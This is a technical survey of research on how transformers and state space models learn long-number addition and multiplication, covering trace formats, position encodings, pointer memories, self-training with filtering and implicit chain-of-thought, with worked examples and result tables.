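| `43c+1d(0,63)` | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, with no carry |
| `4d+b(0,463)` | 3 + 1 = 4, with no carry |
| `e+^(0,4463)` | 4 plus nothing is 4 |
| `4463` | The answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column that the model is adding, so `e` is a 4 in that column. In the next line, the model drops the marked digits and marks the digits to their left. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far.

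This is close to the trace of Nye and colleagues, but Hou and colleagues added the letters and changed the position encoding.

The Hard-ALiBi encoding limits some of the attention heads, the parts of each layer that select which earlier tokens to read. Some can read only the most recent token, others only the last two or the last three, and so on. The remaining heads can read every earlier token but get no information about position. To copy text, the model uses the limited heads to identify the last few tokens and the unlimited heads to find an earlier place where the same tokens occur, then writes whatever came next there. This can work for text of any length because it doesn't depend on how far back the earlier copy is.

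Hou and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million weights from scratch on operands of 2 to 50 digits. Each digit was a single token in a vocabulary of 24. The model reached 98% exact-match accuracy on 288 sums of two 100-digit numbers. It could also add numbers of different lengths, such as a 92-digit number and a 17-digit number.

A trace for adding two 100-digit numbers contains about 15,000 operand and answer digits, so to reach 98% accuracy the model must make fewer than one mistake in 700,000 tokens. It did this while reading at most 500 tokens at a time, enough for the last two or three lines of the trace. This works because each line contains everything needed to write the next one.

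Of the setups Hou and colleagues compared, only the combination of Hard-ALiBi and the trace extended far beyond 50 digits. The alternatives included ordinary ALiBi (which gradually weakens attention to distant tokens), no position encoding, and models that wrote the answer directly. Hou and colleagues don't report a run without the letters, so it isn't clear how much the marking contributes.

Accuracy on the longer sums also varied considerably between five runs that differed only in their random starting weights. This makes reported figures hard to compare. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization but Not Robustly* (2024) trained models on sums of up to 40 digits. Hou and colleagues cite it as reaching 100 digits, while Abbe and colleagues, who use the median run, cite 65.

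The same method works for multiplication if one number has a fixed length. To multiply 4324 by 135, the model takes one digit of 4324 at a time, multiplies it by the whole of 135 and adds the carry:

| Marked digit | Product with 135 | Plus the carry | Joins the answer | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 540 | 540 | 0 | 54 |
| 2 | 270 | 324 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 405 | 437 | 7 | 43 |
| 4 | 540 | 583 | 3 | 58 |

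Two more lines bring down the remaining 58, and the answer is 583740. Hou and colleagues again trained on numbers of up to 50 digits. At 100 digits, accuracy was 97.1% with a one-digit multiplier and 96.8% with a three-digit one. Each line involves a bigger calculation than in addition, but the format works because that calculation stays the same size however long the first number is. If the multiplier could grow too, the calculation in each line would grow with it, and the format would no longer have this property.

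A model that copies a number by matching recent tokens may continue from the wrong place if the same run of digits occurs twice. Long runs rarely repeat in random numbers, but nearly every run repeats in a number like 1,000,000,000,001. Hou and colleagues draw every digit at random, so their results don't show how the model handles such numbers.

### Hiding the earlier steps

In the trace above, the model can still attend to older lines and has to learn to ignore them. Abbe and colleagues' "inductive scratchpad" enforces this with an attention mask that hides everything except the question and the previous state while the model writes a new state. The tokens also get new position numbers, so each state appears to come directly after the question. The model therefore writes the thirtieth state under the same conditions as the third.

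A trace can fail just because it needs more steps than in training, even when the input is the same length. In one graph task, the model had to follow links between 24 points to determine whether two of them were connected. The training problems took 6 steps and the test problems took 12, but the questions were the same size. A model with an ordinary trace solved every 6-step problem and failed on the 12-step ones, while a model with the inductive scratchpad could handle both.

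For addition, Abbe and colleagues tested two formats. One rotates the operands so that the digits to be added are always the last ones. For 46 + 98, the states are:

| State | First operand | Second operand | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `fs$46` | `ih$98` | `$kckn` | 0 |
| After the units | `6fs$4` | `8ih$9` | `4$kck` | 1 |
| After the tens | `46fs$` | `98ih$` | `44$kc` | 1 |
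| End | – | – | `144$kc` | – |

The letters are random filler, and the dollar signs separate them from the digits. At each step, the last character of each operand moves to the front, and a new answer digit pushes one filler letter off the end. When both operands end in a dollar sign, the model has used all the digits, and the answer is to the left of the dollar sign in the answer field. The starting question also counts as a state, so the model discards it after the first step.

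The other format puts the digits at random positions among blank spaces. Each state contains a pointer to the current digit of each operand, such as `[01]4` for a 4 in position 1, and the model moves the pointers left until it has used all the digits.

Abbe and colleagues trained networks with about 10 million weights from scratch, using one token per character, and ran each experiment ten times. With rotation, a model trained on numbers of up to 4 digits could add 26-digit numbers in the median run. With random spaces, a model trained on up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers in the median run. They compare this with a similar recursive trace by Shen and colleagues, which had no mask. A model trained on that trace with up to 10 digits could add numbers of only 12 or 13 digits, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

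The filler makes the jump from 4 digits to 26 easier than it sounds. Abbe and colleagues padded every operand to the same width, enough for 30 digits, in both training and testing. A 26-digit problem therefore has the same number of tokens as a 4-digit one, and the model never has to use a position it didn't see in training. The fixed width also limits how long the numbers can be. They needed the filler because their network learned a separate vector for each position, and they expect relative position encodings to make it less necessary.

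### Why some formats extend and others don't

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, offer a way to predict which formats will extend to longer numbers. They build on RASP, a small programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. Each line of a RASP program corresponds to roughly one layer, and programs have no loops because a network has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions. A program can check which of two tokens comes first or move to the next token, but it can't, for example, calculate the position halfway through the prompt.

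They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. Ordinary addition fits these conditions poorly because the program would have to calculate positions to find the two digits in a column, and because carries move from right to left while the answer is written from left to right. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, all 20 runs at every training length up to 45 digits scored about 0% on longer sums.

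Zhou and colleagues then changed the format so that a short program could do the addition. They put a letter in front of each digit and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 = 91 becomes `a5b4+a3b7>b1a9`. The model finds the digits for column b by locating earlier occurrences of `b` and reading the digit after each one, a simple operation that transformers learn readily. They took the letters from a longer list, starting at a random point, so that all of them appeared in training. Position Coupling, a later method, puts similar information into the position encoding and leaves the text unchanged.

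Zhou and colleagues tested the labelled format on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries (a three-digit example is 381 + 619 = 1000). Most runs were perfect once the training data included numbers of more than 40 digits. Hou and colleagues achieved a larger extension, but the labelled format needs far less text. The model doesn't write any carries, and its output grows in proportion to the number of digits, while a trace that recopies the operands grows with the square of that number.

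When answers were written in the usual order, models trained with labelled digits could add random 50-digit numbers but failed on sums with long chains of carries. A program that checks just a few columns can solve nearly all random sums. When Zhou and colleagues trained on equal shares of short and long chains, models that wrote answers in the usual order also generalised to sums with long chains. Labels thus let the model find the right digits, but handling long chains of carries also requires either reversed answers or more varied training data.

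The conjecture also explains how a trace can do harm. Zhou and colleagues trained models to find the most frequent letter in a string, a task with a short RASP-L program. The models could do it on longer strings without any trace. A natural trace for this task lists how often each letter occurs, then gives the most frequent one, so `abbcbacb` leads to `2a2c4b` and then `b`. Models trained on this trace did much worse on longer strings, even when judged only on the final answer. A network can compare frequencies internally without producing exact numbers, but the trace requires it to produce them and to sort the letters. Listing the letters in order of appearance instead didn't help much.

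Parity lets us compare good and bad traces on a single task. One trace labels the bits and lists only the ones, with a sign for the running answer, so `a0b0c1d1e0` leads to `+c-d+`. With this trace, some models trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, and all models trained on strings of up to 45 bits were. Another trace gives the last digit of the number of ones and then the answer. Models learned the training data more easily with this trace than with none, but they didn't generalise to longer strings because they still had to count all the ones in a single step. The running answer used by Anil and colleagues lacked the labels of the better trace, though the two experiments also differ in model and training.

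A trace helps when each new token is easier for the network to produce than the direct answer would have been. How natural the trace looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture is informal. It can't be used to predict how far a model will extend to longer inputs, and nobody can reliably find the shortest program that fits a given training set. Abbe and colleagues are also sceptical. They don't expect a large network with random starting weights to learn a task easily just because a short program exists, since such a network mixes many computations. Hou and colleagues wrote a RASP program for their tape format. The program's size grows only slowly with the number of steps it can carry out, but it breaks some of the RASP-L rules and works only if no run of a given length occurs twice on the tape.

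### Reading digits from an external memory

The most extreme extension so far is in *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025), which uses state space models. These models read text one token at a time and keep a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at every token in its context. The fixed memory reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but it also limits what the model can do alone. If the memory has $S$ possible states when the model begins its answer, the model can give at most about $S$ different answers, and sums of long enough numbers have more possible answers than that.

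Malach and colleagues gave the model a memory tool that stores the problem and the model's own notes. The model can move a pointer one token to the left or right and ask for the token under it. To add 4867 and 5386, it proceeds like this:

1. It moves one pointer to the right until it reads the plus sign and the other until it reads the equals sign, then moves each one step back, to the 7 and the 6.
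2. It reads both digits, writes down 3 with a carry of 1, and moves both pointers to the left.
3. It repeats this for the remaining columns until neither pointer is on a digit.
4. It moves a pointer backwards over its notes and writes out the answer, leading digit first.

In each column, the model uses the two digits it has just received and the carry it has just written. It doesn't have to search for anything or copy the operands, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

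Mamba, a state space model with about 130 million weights, learned from such traces for numbers of up to 5 digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. An answer counted as correct only if every step matched the intended algorithm. For multiplication by a one-digit or two-digit number, the model generalised from 10 digits to 1,000, also with 100% accuracy. All these figures are for the better of two runs.

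Malach and colleagues also trained Mamba without the pointers, in four ways:

| Training data | Numbers of up to 5 digits | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, usual order | perfect | little or no success |
| Answer only, reversed | perfect | little or no success |
| One call to a calculator | perfect | little or no success |
| Same trace, but the model predicts what the pointers read | poor | – |

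Limited memory can't explain these failures, since a network of this size has more than enough room for a six-digit sum. The calculator also does the addition, so the model only has to copy the two numbers into the command and the result into the answer, but even this didn't extend to longer numbers.

The trace without the tool did worst, but it isn't a fair test of traces in general because it was designed for a model that receives the digits from outside. Without the tool, the model has to work out where each pointer is after a long series of moves and recall the digit there, a hard step of the kind that counts against a format under RASP-L.

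Transformers trained on the same traces with the tool could not extend addition beyond the trained lengths. But Pythia, a standard transformer design, extended multiplication by a one-digit number from 10 digits to 20 with 79% accuracy. These transformers used rotary encoding, with neither Hard-ALiBi nor column labels. The experiment therefore shows that the tool isn't enough for an ordinary transformer, but it did not test one with a more suitable encoding.

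### One digit per token in every experiment

All the arithmetic experiments used single-digit tokens. Hou and colleagues gave each digit and each marked digit its own token. Abbe and colleagues made every character a token, as did Zhou and colleagues. Malach and colleagues used pointers that read one digit at a time.

| Experiment | Trained on | Longest reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, addition | 2 to 50 digits | 98% at 100 digits |
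| Hou and colleagues, multiplication by three digits | 2 to 50 digits | 96.8% at 100 digits |
| Abbe and colleagues, rotated operands | up to 4 digits | 26 digits in the median run |
| Abbe and colleagues, random spaces | up to 10 digits | 18 digits in the median run |
| Zhou and colleagues, labelled and reversed | up to 45 digits | 50 digits, perfect in most runs |
| Malach and colleagues, Mamba with pointers | up to 5 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits |

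None of these results shows that the same formats would work with three-digit tokens, and some formats couldn't be used with them unchanged. For example, Zhou and colleagues put labels between the digits, which would force a tokenizer that normally groups digits in threes to split them. This might be a practical way to get single-digit tokens from such a tokenizer, but the model would have to learn from digits it rarely saw separately in pretraining.

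Recopying would run into a different difficulty. In the format of Hou and colleagues, the operands lose digits at the back while the answer gains digits at the front. Leaving the marks aside, suppose an operand shrinks from 43241 to 4324 while an answer grows from 463 to 4463:

| Grouping | Operand before and after | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 432\|41, then 432\|4 | 463, then 446\|3 |
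| Right-to-left | 43\|241, then 4\|324 | 463, then 4\|463 |

Left-to-right grouping leaves most of the operand unchanged but shifts every token boundary in the answer. Right-to-left grouping does the opposite. Either way, the model would have to split part of each line into new tokens, so it could no longer do the simple copying that the format depends on.

One remedy is to group digits from the right and process a whole three-digit token at each step. Each line of the trace would then remove and add whole tokens, and the trace would have a third as many steps. But Xiao and Liu's guarantee holds only if the training data covers every possible step, which is impractical with a million pairs of three-digit tokens. The model would therefore have to generalise to unseen pairs as well as to longer numbers.

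## Multiplication when both numbers grow longer

To multiply two numbers on paper, a person multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other. An $m$-digit and an $n$-digit number have $m \times n$ of these partial products, so doubling both lengths quadruples their number, while it only doubles the number of columns in an addition. The person then has to sum the partial products column by column. Number the digits of each operand from the right, starting at 0, and write $t_k$ for the total of column $k$, including the carry $c_k$ that arrives there. With $c_0 = 0$ and missing digits counted as 0, the method described in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives the answer digit $s_k$ and the next carry:

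$$t_k = c_k + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\, b_{k-i}, \qquad s_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor$$

For 37 × 925, the hundreds column contains 7 × 9 and 3 × 2, which add up to 69. Adding the 3 carried from the tens column gives 72, so the hundreds digit is 2 and the 7 is carried to the thousands column.

When a model adds two numbers, each column has at most two digits and a carry of 1. When it multiplies two 20-digit numbers, the longest column has 20 partial products and the carry can be nearly 180. At 40 digits, both figures double. Hou and colleagues avoided this growth by keeping one of the two numbers at a fixed length.

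Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, proved that some transformers need written working to multiply long numbers reliably. Their theorem covers models with a fixed number of layers and attention heads, in which each head can read only a fixed number of tokens at a time. Unless the number of extra tokens used for working grows at least in proportion to the length of the operands, the chance of a fully correct product shrinks exponentially. Reversing the answer, which helps with addition, doesn't help here. Without enough extra tokens, such a model predicts a digit in the middle of the product barely better than chance, whichever end it starts from, even if all the earlier digits are correct.

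The theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary attention, which can blend information from every token. It is also of little use for the lengths in actual experiments, because the one case with explicit constants applies only to numbers of more than 8,192 bits, or roughly 2,500 decimal digits. Baliga and Kim also show that it is enough for the number of extra tokens to grow in proportion to the length, but their construction uses a fast Fourier transform. Traces that imitate long multiplication instead grow with the product of the two lengths.

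### Adding many numbers with a running total

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, began with the second half of the problem, which is to add up a list when both the list and the numbers in it get longer. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the full text is

`057+048+096=000>750>501>102`

After the equals sign, the model writes a running total, starting at zero and adding one number at a time. The totals are in reversed format, and every number is padded with zeros to the length of the longest possible answer.

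The trace lets the model add only two numbers at a time. Without it, the units digit of the answer depends on the 7, the 8 and the 6, so the model has to read more digits as the list grows.

To help the model find those two numbers, Cho and colleagues used Position Coupling. A transformer with learned position vectors normally numbers its tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on. Position Coupling gives the same number, or label, to tokens that belong together, such as the units digits of all the operands. Cho and colleagues and, independently, McLeish and colleagues (who called it Abacus) had introduced the method with one label per token. For long lists, each token now gets two labels, one for its place value and one for its number's place in the list:

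| Text | Meaning | List label | Place labels, in written order |
|---|---|---|---|
| `057` | first operand | 1 | 4, 3, 2 |
| `048` | second operand | 2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| `096` | third operand | 3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| `000` | starting total | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| `750` | 0 + 57 = 57 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| `501` | 57 + 48 = 105 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| `102` | 105 + 96 = 201 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

Every units digit has place label 2, every tens digit 3 and every hundreds digit 4 (the separators get 1). The two numbers in each addition always share a list label. To write `501`, for example, the model adds the operand and the total with list label 2 (`048` and `750`), matching digits by their place labels.

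The network learns a separate vector for each label. In training, the program shifts all of a problem's labels by a random amount, so that short problems also use the high labels, up to a preset maximum of 40. The network has therefore trained on every label in a 30-digit number. The maximum also limits how long the test problems can be.

Cho and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 500,000 sums of 2 to 10 numbers with 1 to 10 digits each, using single-digit tokens. They then tested 1,000 problems for every combination of up to 30 numbers and up to 30 digits, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole trace was right. On every combination, median accuracy was at least 67.8% for their standard network (six layers, 63 million weights) and at least 90.0% for a network with two layers of two attention heads each.

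For thirty 30-digit numbers, the model has to write 1,023 tokens without a mistake, so 90% accuracy means an error rate of about one in 10,000 tokens. But the smaller network was one of twelve shapes that Cho and colleagues compared, and they suspect that chance explains much of the difference between shapes. The lower figure may therefore be a better guide to what another training run would achieve.

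### The same trace with other position encodings

Cho and colleagues also trained two other versions of the standard network on the same traces, one with no position encoding and one with FIRE, which learns how strongly attention should depend on the distance between tokens. Both could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits and failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. Without the trace, all three networks, including the one with Position Coupling, almost always failed on sizes beyond those in training. The large extension therefore requires both the trace and the labels.

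The parity task gives a similar result. Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models had failed on longer strings with a running-answer trace. Cho and colleagues used the same trace but gave each bit the same position label as its step in the trace. Their model was nearly perfect on strings of up to 100 bits, while models with FIRE or no position encoding did well only up to 35. This fits Anil and colleagues' conclusion that their models couldn't find the right bit in a longer string.

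The attention patterns of the addition models also fit this explanation. In a one-layer model trained with the trace and the labels, each head mostly attended to one digit of the problem and one digit of the trace at each step. In a FIRE model without a trace, a head attended to eleven positions at once when there were eleven numbers to add.

### A two-stage trace for multiplication

The multiplication trace first multiplies one number by each digit of the other, then adds up the results. For 37 × 925 = 34225, the text is

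`37*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243`

| Stage | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | `581` | 37 × 5 = 185 |
| | `470` | 37 × 2 = 74 |
| | `333` | 37 × 9 = 333 |
| Running totals | `58100` | 185 |
| | `52900` | 185 + 740 = 925 |
| | `52243` | 925 + 33300 = 34225 |

The rows don't include the zeros that turn 74 into 740 and 333 into 33300. Instead, the labels convey the shift. Each token now has three:

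- The first label matches each digit of 37 with the same place in every row.
- The second matches each digit of 925 with the row it produces and with the running total that first includes that row.
- The third gives the place value in the final product, so the last digit of 185 counts as units, that of 74 as tens and that of 333 as hundreds.

The trace doesn't state the carries, but the model can work them out from a fixed number of digits. Within a row, the carry is never more than 8. In 37 × 5, the units column is 7 × 5 = 35 and the model has written 5, so nothing was carried in and 3 must be carried out. The tens column is then 3 × 5 + 3 = 18. This works in every column, however long the first number is.

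Cho and colleagues trained the standard network on 500,000 products in which both numbers had up to 10 digits. The median accuracy over four runs was at least 78.55% for every combination of lengths up to a 20-digit number times a 15-digit number. With FIRE or no position encoding, networks trained on the same trace got some products of two 12-digit numbers right but didn't extend much further. Without the trace, none of the networks learned to multiply reliably even at the trained lengths. McLeish and colleagues had used labels without a trace and got nearly perfect accuracy at the trained lengths, but almost none beyond them. Cho and colleagues suspect that the two teams' results at the trained lengths differ because they programmed the attention layers differently.

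One obstacle to longer products is the length of the trace. Its format requires 310 digits for two 10-digit numbers, 840 for a 20-digit number times a 15-digit one, and 2,730 for two 30-digit numbers. Swapping the operands in the second example increases the length to 1,020 digits, because the second number determines how many rows there are.

The labels mark which digits the network should combine, so the experimenter has to know the algorithm and encode it in advance. Golowich, Jelassi and Brandfonbrener (2025) address this in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* with a variant in which the transformer learns to predict the labels itself.

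The labels also depend on single-digit tokens, since a three-digit token covers three places. Grouping digits from the right would allow one label per token, but the model would then have to multiply two three-digit numbers in a single forward pass.

### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication looks hard because researchers write the problem on a single line, which puts related digits far apart. On this view, Position Coupling partly restores the two-dimensional layout of multiplication on paper. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers on a grid where each step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and, when applied repeatedly, multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error.

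This network had a much easier task than a language model because the grid already contained all the partial products, and it only had to move and add them. Transformers trained on the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but they failed when the program applied it repeatedly to larger grids, so the layout alone isn't enough for them.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, left more of the work to the network. Their agent moves around a grid and reads or writes one digit at a time, much like the pointers of Malach and colleagues. It learned decimal multiplication from 10,000 traces with numbers of up to 5 digits, then multiplied 180-digit numbers without a mistake. The test at that length used ten random pairs and the 100 pairs in which each number repeats a single digit, which Papazov and colleagues had found hardest.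 The increase in length from training to testing is far larger than Cho and colleagues achieved, but the agent isn't a transformer and works only with its grid.

### Training on the model's own traces

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, extended multiplication without any position labels. They trained a six-layer transformer with 14 million weights from scratch, with one token per character and no position encoding. Their trace is in reversed format throughout, including the operands, so 37 × 925 becomes

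`73*529=581+0470(5290)+00333=52243`

Here the zeros for the shift are in the text, and the brackets contain the running total. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The model trains on 5 million problems with correct traces, in which both numbers have up to 5 digits.
2. It writes its own traces for slightly longer problems, such as a 6-digit number times a 1-digit number.
3. A filter removes traces that are probably wrong.
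4. The model trains on the remaining traces together with the earlier data, and the next round moves on to slightly longer problems again.

The second number also grows one digit at a time, so getting from 5 × 5 digits to 6 × 6 takes six rounds. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues chose these small steps because the model did poorly when they went straight to 6 × 6.

Without filtering, accuracy on 6 × 6 problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds, because the model was training on its own mistakes. Most wrong traces were too short, often because the model had left out a step. The first filter therefore removes any trace more than 10 tokens shorter than the longest in its batch, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

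The second filter is a majority vote. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds and kept a trace only if at least four of the models produced it exactly. On problems with a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the traces that passed the vote were correct. The vote helped more than the length filter, and using both gave nearly perfect accuracy on problems with two 6-digit numbers.

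With both filters, the models were nearly perfect up to 9 × 9 digits at round 31 and took 41 rounds to reach 10 × 10. Models trained on a faster schedule, which added more length combinations per round as training went on, reached perfect accuracy at 10 × 10 in 19 rounds. The faster schedules for addition and copying used test accuracy to decide which lengths to add, which requires an answer key. The multiplication schedule may have benefited from similar information.

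Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. When all five trained on one shared set of generated traces, they did worse on longer problems than when each trained on its own set. Generating five times as much data for a single model, without a filter, also worsened results. The method therefore needs five models in parallel, which multiplies the compute needed for training.

The method also needs a first model that can already handle numbers slightly longer than those it was trained on. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues say that models trained on products without intermediate steps generalise too poorly to longer numbers for the method to work, so the steps in the trace make the first round possible. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the method can fail to get started even for addition. When they began with 3 to 7 digits and added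 two digits per round, training on the model's own answers brought little or no improvement.

Shin and colleagues had more success when they built the answers to long sums by joining the model's answers to shorter ones. For example, its answers to 11 + 22 and 33 + 44 combine to give 1133 + 2244 = 3377. This method gives the wrong answer if a carry crosses from one block to the next, so they filtered out those cases. The trained model could still solve sums with such carries, perhaps because it had learned to carry within blocks. Shin and colleagues didn't test multiplication, where joining answers wouldn't work because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other.

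### Adding a few long examples

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier and simpler approach called priming, which adds a few long problems, with correct answers, to a training set of short ones. Its models used single-digit tokens and no trace. They were encoders, which predict all the digits of the answer at once. The first number had up to 5 digits and the second up to 3.

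Without priming, the models multiplied almost perfectly at these lengths but got no products right when the first number had 6 digits. Models with the same relative position encodings could go from 5-digit to 15-digit addition, so the encoding alone didn't cause the failure. Jelassi and colleagues replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with ones whose first number had 35 digits. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on 35-digit numbers and stayed nearly 100% on 5-digit ones. Fine-tuning a finished model on 35-digit problems took about 1,000 examples, and the model lost the ability to multiply the short numbers.

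The model may have trained on more than 50 different long problems. Jelassi and colleagues describe fixing only the first number of each example and drawing a new second number on each pass. Over 1,500 passes, that would give up to 75,000 different long problems.

Priming teaches a new length efficiently, but it isn't length generalisation, because the training data contains correct answers of that length. A model primed with 35-digit numbers learned no other new length. When Jelassi and colleagues primed a model with only even lengths, it failed on the odd ones. To cover every length from 6 to 35 digits, they had to include a total of 500 examples spanning all of those lengths.

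Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues call their method an automated form of priming. Their final model has also trained on problems as long as those it solves, but it generated the answers itself, and only the first model needed to be given correct ones. In each round, the model generalises to slightly longer problems. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model never trained on the longer problems.

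| Experiment | Correct answers supplied up to | Longer problems in training | Largest size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 10 × 10 digits | none | 20 × 15 digits, at least 78.55% |
| Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues | 5 × 5 digits | the model's own filtered traces | 10 × 10 digits, perfect in tests |
| Jelassi and colleagues | 5 × 3 digits, plus 50 examples at 35 × 3 | the 50 examples | 35 × 3 digits, nearly 100% |

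## Learning multiplication from steps that are later removed

The traces that let a transformer multiply are long, and generating each token takes a forward pass. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, asked whether a model could use a trace only during training. They first trained the model to write the whole trace, then deleted the trace from the training text a few tokens at a time until only the problem and the answer were left. Researchers call this implicit chain-of-thought training. The finished model answers directly, but it was trained on the intermediate results.

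### Deleting the trace from the left

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 12 layers and 117 million weights. A four-digit problem takes nine tokens (eight digits and the multiplication sign), so these are single-digit tokens. Every number is in reversed format, including the operands. For 47 × 36 = 1692, the trace contains 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1410, and the training text shrinks like this:

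| Tokens deleted | Training text |
|---|---|
| 0 | `74*63=282+0141=2961` |
| 3 | `74*63=+0141=2961` |
| 6 | `74*63=41=2961` |
| 8 | `74*63==2961` |

For longer numbers, the trace also includes running totals. It has 46 tokens for two four-digit numbers and 246 for two nine-digit numbers. The schedule removed eight more tokens with each pass through the 808,000 training problems, so a nine-digit trace was fully removed after about 31 passes.

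For each size, the training problems had operands of exactly that length, and so did the 1,000 test problems. These are the exact-match accuracies for GPT-2 Small:

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace, also written at test time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace gradually deleted | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Problem and answer only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

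At nine digits, the model that wrote no trace was about eleven times as fast as the one that wrote it out. At 11 digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer multiply accurately with the whole trace removed, but with only part of it removed, the model was still over 70% accurate and four times as fast as with the full trace. None of these results shows length generalisation, because the training and test numbers always had the same length.

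Training fails easily with this method because each deletion suddenly changes what the model has to predict. Accuracy on seven-digit numbers fell to zero at one point and recovered only with two precautions. The first was to reset the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights, after each deletion, because it keeps running averages from earlier training. The second was to delete a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, so that the model had already trained on some examples from the next stage. Deleting sixteen tokens per pass instead of eight also failed. Even with the full method, one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed never learned to answer without the trace, so the 99% is the accuracy of a successful run.

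Deleting from the right-hand end worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the early steps are easier to absorb because the model can spread that work over all the tokens of the problem. The last steps depend on the earlier ones and come only a few tokens before the answer.

An earlier method, which used three networks, was more complex and less effective than gradual deletion. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher to write the trace, a second network to predict the teacher's internal states from the problem alone, and a third to turn those predictions into an answer. With GPT-2 Medium, the method reached 96% accuracy on five-digit numbers, compared with 2% for direct training. With GPT-2 Small, it reached only 10%.

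### What each digit of a product depends on

For each digit of the product, a model has to work out a column sum and a carry. The partial products in column $k$ add up to $s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$, and adding the carry $c_k$ gives the total $t_k$. The last digit of $t_k$ is the answer digit $d_k$, and the remaining digits are the carry into the next column.

For 47 × 36, the digits are $a_0 = 7$, $a_1 = 4$, $b_0 = 6$ and $b_1 = 3$:

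| Column $k$ | Column sum $s_k$ | Carry in $c_k$ | Total $t_k$ | Digit $d_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The digits give 1692 when read from the bottom up. The total $t_k$ contains everything the next column needs, but the answer shows only its last digit, so after writing the 9 of 49, the model still has to find the 4.

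When adding two numbers, the model can recover the carry from the previous column and the digit it has just written, because a carry is either 0 or 1. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, a carry can be as large as 35, and the model can recover only the last digit of the carry into a column from the digit written there. This is enough for the first three answer digits, since the carry into the tens column is never more than 8. From the fourth digit on, the model has to go back to the operands and account for earlier columns too. The units digit depends on one partial product, the tens digit on three, the hundreds digit on six and the thousands digit on ten.

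### Inside a model that learned and one that didn't

Bai, Pres and colleagues used this formula to compare two models in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. Both were small transformers with two layers of four attention heads, trained from scratch on the same 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers in reversed format, with one token per digit. One was trained with a trace that lost eight tokens per pass, and after 13 passes it solved all 1,000 test problems. The other was trained on only problems and answers, and it solved about 1% of the test problems, although around 81% of its individual digits were correct. Training it for 60 passes didn't help, and neither did using twelve layers of eight heads.

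GPT-2 Small had reached 29% on the same task with direct training. It was pretrained and was trained on ten times as many examples, which may explain the difference.

Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time and measured the effect on every answer digit, to see which operand digits each model used. In the successful model, each answer digit depended on all the operand digits that the formula requires, while in the other model the middle answer digits lacked some of these dependencies. They also tried to estimate the total $t_k$ from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state as it wrote $d_k$. The estimates were far more accurate for the successful model. For 47 × 36, an accurate estimate would be about 49 when the model writes 9.

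The successful model divides the work between its two layers. In the first layer, each attention head reads mostly one pair of digits, one from each operand, and stores the result at the current token, with different pairs stored at different tokens. The hundreds digit depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$, $a_0b_2$ and the total of the tens column. To write it, the heads in the second layer read the few earlier tokens that hold the matching pairs. Some of these tokens are digits of the second operand, which fits the suspicion that the model spreads the absorbed steps over the problem.

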